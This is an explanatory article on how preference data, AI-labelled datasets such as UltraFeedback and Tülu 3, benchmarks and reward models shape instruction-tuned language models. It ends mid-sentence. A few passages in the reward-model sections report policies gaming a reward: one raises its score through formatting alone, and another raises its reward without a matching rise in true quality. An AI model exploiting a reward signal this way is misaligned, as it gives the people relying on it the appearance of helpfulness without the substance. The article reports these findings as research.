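# What preference data adds to language models that already follow instructions

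## What is preference data, and what counts as an already instruction-tuned model?

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label showing which answer was preferred. People make these judgements in some datasets, but in most open ones a language model makes them. Developers of chat assistants use this data late in training, after a model has learned to follow instructions, to try to make its answers more useful. How much it adds at that stage depends heavily on the model's earlier training, which papers often describe imprecisely.

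### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many papers call instruction tuning, makes answering the normal behaviour. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to give each example answer a higher probability. If x is the prompt, y is the example answer and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y, the goal of SFT is to maximize the average of log π(y|x) over the dataset.

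That objective has no term for any answer other than the example. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka writes that an SFT example can demonstrate tone, format, facts and level of detail, but not what distinguishes it from another acceptable answer. A preference pair supplies that comparison, as in this invented one for the prompt "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

> Chosen: "Yes. Cool it within an hour of cooking, seal it in a bag or tub, and use it within a month or so. Reheat it only once, until it is steaming all the way through."

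> Rejected: "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. Rice is a staple food for billions of people, and freezing is a popular way to keep many foods fresh for longer. Make sure that you use a suitable container. You can then reheat the rice whenever you need it."

Both answers are true, and either could appear in an SFT dataset. The pair adds the information that the first is better than the second for this prompt, but not why. The chosen answer includes the safety details, is shorter, and omits the remark about billions of people, so a model trained on this pair alone could learn any of these differences. Only many pairs with different accidental features can separate the intended quality from the rest.

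Comparisons are also practical because a reviewer can often pick the clearer of two explanations faster than they can write a good one. Raschka argues, however, that consistent demonstrations can teach a style by themselves, and he would add preference training only to address a measured failure that pairs of responses represent well.

Running more SFT on only the chosen answers in a preference dataset can make a model worse. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Zephyr*, using Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. After SFT on a dialogue dataset, the model scored 6.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test graded by GPT-4. Another round of SFT, on the top-ranked answers of a preference dataset, lowered the score to 6.19, while one round of training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers instead raised it to 7.00. On AlpacaEval, also judged by GPT-4, the win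 rates were 85.7% after the first SFT, 78.5% after the second and 86.1% after training on the pairs. The gain from the pairs on AlpacaEval was smaller than the reported margin of error of about 1.2 points, so these results show the harm from extra SFT more clearly than the benefit of the pairs. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) offers some theory for why SFT on preferred answers is limited. It improves on the starting model only to the extent that the model's own answers vary in how well people like them, and in general it cannot reach the highest possible win rate.

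Tunstall and colleagues also tried skipping SFT and training the base model directly on preference pairs. The resulting model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and learned the chat format poorly, which is one reason SFT normally comes first.

### From human rankings to AI labels

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked model answers to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the SFT model towards high scores. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy. They were also expensive,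 and by 2023 researchers had begun to use a strong model as the judge, as in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scores the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that most open models that people called "aligned" at that point had only had SFT, and that it took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr appeared that October, using AI labels and no human annotation, with training runs of two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Tülu 2 came out the same autumn. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor in full. That model was trained with about 939,000 prompts for SFT and about 354,000 preference examples, with a last stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

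### The yardsticks

Claims about what preference data adds are based on two kinds of benchmark. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes benchmarks that score responses against a known answer from those that score them by human or simulated preference.

Capability benchmarks are known-answer evaluations. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, MATH has competition problems, and HumanEval runs the model's code against tests. IFEval checks constraints that a short program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs.

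Judge-based benchmarks use a language model to assess answers to open-ended prompts. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10 over two-turn conversations. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare answers in pairs, with Arena-Hard using harder prompts. These tests come closer to measuring what people mean by a helpful answer, but their results also reflect the judge's biases.

The result of a pairwise test is usually a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. The baseline scores 50% against itself. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge returns a probability for each comparison, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A win rate means little unless the baseline is named. Zephyr's final 90.6% on the original AlpacaEval was measured against text-davinci-003, a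 much older OpenAI model, so it isn't comparable to a win rate from AlpacaEval 2.

Length distorts these scores badly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the same GPT-4 Turbo model to be concise or to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers ran from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression on the judge's verdicts:

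P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term stands for quality, the length term for the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction term for how hard the prompt is. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the regression, then averaging again over the 805 instructions, gives the length-controlled win rate. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long. The correction narrows the range for GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6% and raises the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It controls only for length, so other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists, still affect the score.

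Those human votes come from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than three million about a year later. Dubois and colleagues treat it as a "silver standard" because visitors, too, may respond more to an answer's surface features than to its accuracy.

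Arena results come as ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players know. Chiang and colleagues now fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that they find better suited to estimation than the original Elo procedure. Only the gap between two ratings carries information. If model A stands d points above model B, then, in the form that *ArtifactArena* (2026) uses,

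P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 176 points, the exponent is −176/400 = −0.44, and 10 to that power is about 0.363. Dividing 1 by 1.363 gives 0.734, so A wins about 73% of the time. Coincidentally, Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT baseline in 73.4% of comparisons. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of two OpenAI models at 1,224 and 1,314 points, a gap of 90, where the stronger model still loses 37% of the votes.

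The same arithmetic links Elo to reward models. One unit of difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). (That paper prints the exponent without the minus sign, so there the gap has to run the other way.)

An AlpacaEval score compares a model with a single baseline, while an Elo rating draws on comparisons with many opponents. *JudgeArena* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust a single baseline. First, preferences may not be transitive, so a model can beat the baseline but lose to another model that the baseline beats. Second, a judge may favour its own answers. *JudgeArena* still uses an AI judge, but has it vote on past Arena match-ups and computes Elo ratings from those votes.

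### Two starting points

"Already instruction-tuned" can describe two kinds of model. The first is an SFT checkpoint, which has been trained on example answers but not on preference pairs. Tülu-3-8B-SFT is one, and the Tülu team released it separately, so anyone can train it further. The second is a finished instruct model, which a company releases for chat, normally after its own preference training or reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the standard example.

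The name of an instruction-tuned model is not enough to tell whether it was also trained on preference data. Tunstall and colleagues list Mistral-Instruct v0.1 as an SFT model in one table, but in another they mark its training method with a dash, meaning the information is not public. A paper that says it "improves an instruction-tuned model" may have started from a model with or without preference training.

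The results that Lambert and colleagues report for three models with 8 billion parameters, all built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, give an idea of how far apart the two can be:

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 24.2 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
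| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 86.3 |

On IFEval, GSM8K and MATH, Meta's Llama Instruct already scores within a point of the Tülu checkpoint after DPO (the middle column). If the Tülu pairs could raise any 8B model to that checkpoint's scores and no further, the SFT checkpoint would gain 8.3 points on IFEval and Llama Instruct would gain half a point. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama Instruct would gain about nine points and the SFT checkpoint about 21. This is a comparison of headroom, not a test of one dataset on both models, and the Tülu and Meta recipes differ in much besides the preference stage.

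The same pairs plausibly do less for a model that has already been through preference training. Many pairs teach the same few behaviors, such as following the stated constraints and getting to the point. The model has already been trained on these, perhaps with better data, so its ordinary answers already resemble the chosen ones. The answers in the dataset may also come from weaker models, in which case even the chosen answer can be worse than what the model would have written.

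Gains from further training tend to be small, but they can be large. In Lambert and colleagues' evaluation, Nemotron, which Nvidia trained further from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scores 66.1% on the judge-based AlpacaEval 2, against 33.4% for the original model. But its IFEval score falls from 88.0 to 79.9, and its average over all twelve tests drops by two points. A reader could therefore conclude that the original model had enormous room to improve or that further training damaged it, depending on whether they saw only the AlpacaEval 2 scores or only the IFEval scores.

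Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by building the SFT checkpoint themselves. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They ran SFT on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B using the Tülu data, then applied DPO with each of five open preference datasets, holding the training settings constant. Comparing scores before and after DPO therefore shows the effect of the preference stage alone.

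Even such a checkpoint shows some influence from preference data. Part of the Tülu SFT data consists of answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had already been through preference training, so the checkpoint learns to imitate their outputs. The influence on InstructGPT's SFT baseline was more direct, because Ouyang and colleagues chose among candidate SFT models by their reward model's score.

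## How are AI-labelled preference datasets made?

Much of the preference data that open projects use to train SFT checkpoints comes from UltraFeedback or from later versions of its procedure, most of which keep the same steps but change the models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4 because the human-labelled datasets of the time were mostly small or covered a single task, such as summarisation.

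### UltraFeedback step by step

The 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets. Cui and colleagues took every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from the training set of FalseQA, whose questions have false premises. They sampled 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered, and 10,000 each from the instruction datasets Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language-processing tasks.

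Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, then answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B and deliberately included several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models in one family tend to write alike, so if one family always gave the best answers, a model trained on the data could learn that family's style instead of what makes an answer good. Including several sizes makes the same style appear in both good and bad answers.

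GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing doubt where the answering model lacks knowledge) and helpfulness. The prompt described each score and included all four answers together, so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for every score.

DPO needs pairs, so most users convert the scores. The usual conversion, which Zephyr made popular and which Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, also use, leaves one pair per prompt, about 64,000 in all. The top-scored answer becomes the chosen one, and a random draw from the other three supplies the rejected one. Suppose the prompt is "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue" and GPT-4 gives these invented scores:

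| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one correct sentence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: one sentence, slightly vague | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C: correct, but three paragraphs long | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 |
| D: one sentence claiming that the sky reflects the sea | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

A becomes the chosen answer, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one. The score gap is only 0.25 points if B is drawn, but 2.75 points if D is drawn, which pairs a true answer with a false one. Standard DPO training treats both pairs the same because the conversion drops the scores. It also drops the reasons, so the data don't show that C lost for ignoring "one sentence" and D for being wrong. Also lost are the ranking of B and C above D and the absolute level of the scores. A would still be "chosen"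 if it had averaged only 4.55.

Discarding most of the comparisons seems harmless. Each prompt has four answers, which can be paired in six ways, so 64,000 prompts could yield about 383,000 pairs. Lambert and colleagues trained models on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs built from the same UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on the largest set did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, with slightly lower scores on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. Adding pairs with new prompts did help. The larger sets still left out the sizes of the score gaps between answers, which turn out to matter more than the discarded comparisons.

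### The Tülu 3 version

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues updated each step. They assembled about 354,000 preference examples and used 271,409 of them for the 8B model. Many of the prompts were reused from SFT. Others came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and from UltraFeedback. The team removed the TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback because TruthfulQA is one of the benchmarks they use to test their models.

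Four models from a newer pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and the rejected one was drawn at random from those with lower means. The team also added on-policy answers, which came from the Tülu SFT checkpoint that they would later train on the data. In 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 8B mix, one answer comes from that checkpoint and the other from a different model. Including such pairs improved average benchmark results compared with using only other models' answers.

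The choice of judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Changing only the random seed in SFT moved the 8B model's average by 0.3 points, so the ranking of judges with close scores means little. They chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheaper and easier to run in bulk.

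The team built nearly 20,000 of the pairs so that no judge had to decide which answer was better. GPT-4o took a prompt with several constraints, such as a request for a packing list of exactly five items in capital letters, and relaxed one of them, perhaps the capitals. An answer to the relaxed prompt breaks a rule of the original, so it can serve as the rejected answer to the original prompt. These pairs clearly raised scores on IFEval.

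For constraints like these, a program can also check the judge's choices. The team generated more than 66,000 further pairs in the normal way and ran the chosen answers through such checks. Only about 26,000 met their constraints. The rest failed to do what the prompt asked, even though the judge preferred them, because a chosen answer only has to score higher than its rival. Using only the pairs that passed added just one point on IFEval and slightly lowered the overall average, and the final mix uses unchecked pairs of this type.

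### Labelling without a strong judge

The method that takes the least work is to assume that the larger model's answer is better, without checking individual pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes Dolci Think DPO, a dataset of 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, writes every chosen answer, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes every rejected one. The rule suited this dataset because its answers include long reasoning, and too few open models showed their reasoning to form a pool of models like UltraFeedback's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests pairs of this kind and reports average benchmark changes of under one point, so the method doesn't guarantee a gain.

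The companion dataset for ordinary chat, Dolci Instruct DPO, combines the rule with judged pairs. The developers first updated the Tülu procedure, with GPT-4.1 as judge and newer models in the pool. The resulting data gave an average of 55.4 over nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 from their older preference data. They suspected that the pool had become too good and the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Ensuring that weak models always supplied some answers raised the average to 56.3, and using the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. In the blue-sky example, this last change would always pair A with D.

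Both methods favour long answers, because judges tend to prefer them and larger models tend to write them. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. *Olmo 3* therefore kept only the chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

A small model can also do the labelling. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) took OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, and gave it a new output layer that scores each answer with a single number. They trained it on 30% of an existing set of human comparisons and let it label the other 70%. The model labels the higher-scoring answer as chosen, and the gap between the two scores measures its confidence. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, its labels matched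 the human ones only 63.8% of the time. The simplest remedy is to keep only the most confident 30% of its labels.

Afzali and colleagues also propose keeping every pair but multiplying its training loss by a weight:

C = 2σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1

Here s₁ is the higher score, s₂ is the lower one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.2 between the scores gives a weight of about 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.91. The table compares both methods with DPO on the complete set of human labels. OPT-125M labels data for OPT-1.3B, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters labels data for Qwen2.5-7B. The figures show how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the answer from the SFT model it started from.

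| Model trained | HH-RLHF data | All human labels (%) | Most confident 30% of weak labels (%) | Weak labels, weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 69.2 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 70.2 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 71.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 65.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 58.5 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 72.7 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

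These figures support the claim in the paper's abstract that the confident subset is substantially better than full human annotation, but only for harmlessness. For helpfulness the two are level, and on the combined data the human labels are better. Weighting does better than the subset, beating the human labels in five rows out of six. But each figure comes from a single run, and the methods start from different SFT models, each trained on the answers that its own labels marked as chosen. If poor labels produced a poor SFT model, the later training had an easier baseline to beat.

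### AI labels against human labels

The first argument for AI labels is that they cost less than human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives prices for a task simpler than preference labelling, marking TikTok comments as hate speech or not. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, nearly 80 times as much as labels from GPT-5.2.

Comparing chatbot answers takes people much longer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 human-labelled comparisons, annotators read an average of about 6,000 characters of conversation and answers before giving a verdict and a written reason. If each judgement took four minutes, it would cost about 80 cents at the £9 an hour that the hate-speech project used as its rate. With three judgements per comparison, labelling the dataset would cost nearly $100,000. This rough estimate is probably low, because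 Wang and colleagues used three to five annotators per comparison and required relevant degrees or work experience for the science and coding questions. An AI judge also costs more when the answers are long, but it needs no recruitment or training.

Agreement between AI labels and human judgments looks surprisingly good, partly because people agree so little with each other. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would agree 33% of the time. Two students agreed on about 56% of the pairs on average, while GPT-4 agreed with an individual student on 59.7% and with the students' majority vote on 68.6%. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement on 300 samples: nearly 80% between people, up to 90.33% between a person and a model, and more than 90% between models.

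Such agreement shows that a model can reasonably stand in for one more annotator, but not that its labels are correct. Models may agree because they share biases, such as favouring long answers, in which case a second AI judge is a weak check on the first. GPT-4 and the students disagreed most clearly on reasoning questions. When Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the correct answers to these, the results closely matched the students' judgments and suggested that GPT-4 had underrated the researchers' model.

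High agreement figures for human data also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they calculated it after keeping the three most similar judgements for each comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three differed widely. The figure therefore describes agreement in the cleaned dataset, not how often two people initially agree. Unlike converted UltraFeedback, the dataset retains ratings of how strongly people preferred one answer, from "slightly better" to "much better".

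Training results haven't settled whether human or AI labels are better. Lambert and colleagues took the prompts from HelpSteer2, an earlier human-labelled Nvidia dataset, and produced new answers and labels with their own procedure. Training on the new version produced a better model than training on the original, but both the answers and the labels had changed, so either could explain the gain.

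Some developers combine human and AI labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing pairs from public sources. People carefully checked a small part using search engines and AI tools, and the team trained a reward model on the growing dataset to find where its predictions were still wrong. Language models then relabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage extended the process to the rest, leaving 26 million for training. Afzali and colleagues used one of the resulting reward models to score their HH-RLHF experiments, so their comparison of AI and human labels relies on a model trained largely on AI-curated data.

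### Datasets in use in 2025 and 2026

Licences also affect which datasets developers can use. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4, whereas their own human labels have a permissive licence. Developers still use UltraFeedback, however, and both Dolci datasets reuse some of its prompts. The Skywork team started from its dataset of about 80,000 pairs to build SynPref-40M, which has 40 million.

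| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Who answered | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 63,967 prompts, four answers each | Six public datasets, including ShareGPT and FLAN | 17 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 8B preference mix (2024) | 271,409 pairs | SFT prompts, WildChat, UltraFeedback, prompts with added constraints | A pool of models, plus the Tülu SFT checkpoint | GPT-4o; some pairs ordered by construction |
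| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2 (2024) | About 80,000 pairs | Existing datasets, including HelpSteer2 and Magpie | Various models, as in the source datasets | People and language models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | WildChat and ShareGPT | 17 models | Three to five people per pair |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | More than 40 public sources | Various, as in the source datasets | People for a small part, language and reward models for the rest |
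| Dolci Think DPO (2025) | 200,000 prompts | Mostly Olmo 3 SFT prompts, plus UltraFeedback | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, with reasoning | Larger-model rule |
| Dolci Instruct DPO (2025) | 259,922 prompts | Mostly Olmo 3 SFT prompts, plus UltraFeedback and 10,000 multi-turn conversations | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, GPT models, a wider pool | Larger-model rule for some pairs, a GPT judge for others |

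## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a training signal?

A preference pair records only which of two answers was preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer a model writes. A reward model supplies that score. Developers usually build a reward model by giving a language model a new output layer, as in the OPT-125M experiments. They then use the scores to improve a model called the policy.

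### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to turn votes into ratings, also links a reward model's scores to preferences. If the two answers in a pair score r_chosen and r_rejected, the predicted probability that the chosen one wins is

P(chosen wins) = e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + e^(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_chosen) gives the second form, since σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training looks for the scores that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimize. Each pair therefore contributes

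loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the reward model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss's slope, which sets how hard training pushes the two scores apart, equals 1 minus the label's predicted probability. It is 0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second, and only 0.05 once the chosen answer leads by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

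The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. An answer that scores 1.2 should usually be preferred to an answer to the same prompt that scores 0.4, but a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself show that an answer is good.

The loss also doesn't account for how much better the chosen answer was. Reward models can still learn the size of a difference if judges disagree. If 69 out of 100 people prefer one answer to another, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' rewards is 0.8. But if an AI judge gives the same verdict every time, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the size of the gap depends more on when training stopped than on the difference in quality.

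### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy needs no further training, but each reply takes n times as much compute to generate.

Developers can also use a reward model instead of the judge to make preference pairs. If the policy writes the answers, the pairs contain its own better and worse attempts, and a method such as DPO can train on them.

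Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy directly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective as maximizing the average, over the training prompts x, of

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the expected score of an answer y that the policy π writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and about 2.3 if the policy's answers are typically ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The penalty is the coefficient λ times the KL. With λ at 0.05, a policy that raises its average score by 0.8 and reaches a KL of 10 incurs a penalty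 of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3.

PPO, RLOO and GRPO are common algorithms for training the policy on the reward model's scores. They sample answers from the policy, compare each answer's score with a baseline, then make answers above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. PPO trains an extra network to estimate the baseline, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score.

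### How accurate are reward models?

The usual test of a reward model is how often it scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a difficult version of this test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random scoring succeeds 25% of the time. Some prompts set a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, that only one of the four answers meets. Another part has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

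An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family has the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1%. It scores 98.4% at detecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they prompted to act as a judge, scores 79.5% overall.

The Skywork models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so their advantage probably comes from the data. In Liu and colleagues' tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small initial set did not improve the model. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, a 70B model.

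The team also compared ways of curating the data in the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, human annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, with search engines and AI tools for checking facts and code. This suggests that the value of human labels came largely from the checking, which makes them much more expensive than quick votes.

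Better data also made the scores less sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, the earlier 70B model was correct 92.1% of the time in the easiest condition and 54.0% in the hardest. The Skywork 8B model was correct 97.0% and 86.5% of the time. A policy trained on a style-sensitive reward model can raise its score through formatting alone, without giving more helpful answers.

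A reward model's accuracy is more useful for picking answers than for training a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, on tests that included math, coding and AlpacaEval 2. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same checkpoint with PPO. Before training, the checkpoint averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Several of the most accurate reward models gave little or no improvement. These had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu checkpoint descended from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward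 model had learned from different prompts than the ones used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own checkpoint rather than download the top-ranked model. They report the best intermediate checkpoint from each run, so the scores don't show whether longer training would have undone the gains.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an earlier benchmark paper, found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after reinforcement learning.

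### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues give one reason for this mismatch. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose one reward model scores three of the policy's answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both rank the answers correctly, but the best answer scores 0.4 above the average under the first model and only 0.02 above it under the second, so the second provides a much weaker training signal.

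Reward variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. In the example, the second model's variance is 400 times smaller, which raises this minimum time about sevenfold.

Multiplying the second model's scores by 20 would solve the toy case, but a real reward model may score excellent answers far above terrible ones and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes. This problem seems especially likely with a policy that is already good, because its answers are mostly decent and differ more subtly than the paired answers in a general dataset.

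To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They used it to relabel UltraFeedback and to label pairs of answers from a small SFT checkpoint, Pythia-2.8B, then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

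| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The exact values matter little because they come from a few reward models, one of them built to be an extreme case.

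For the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models improved true quality faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training this advantage disappeared, because true quality levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM and sometimes fell.

High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the scores are inaccurate. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, including Llama 3.2 instruct models. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so you can't identify it from a single leaderboard.

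### Learning from the policy's own best answers

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training a reward model on the policy's own answers increased the variance. Researchers usually build preference pairs from such answers by sampling N of them and marking the best one as chosen. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns from these pairs when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

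Their simplest case draws the rejected answer separately from the same policy. With unlimited data, the learned score of an answer is then

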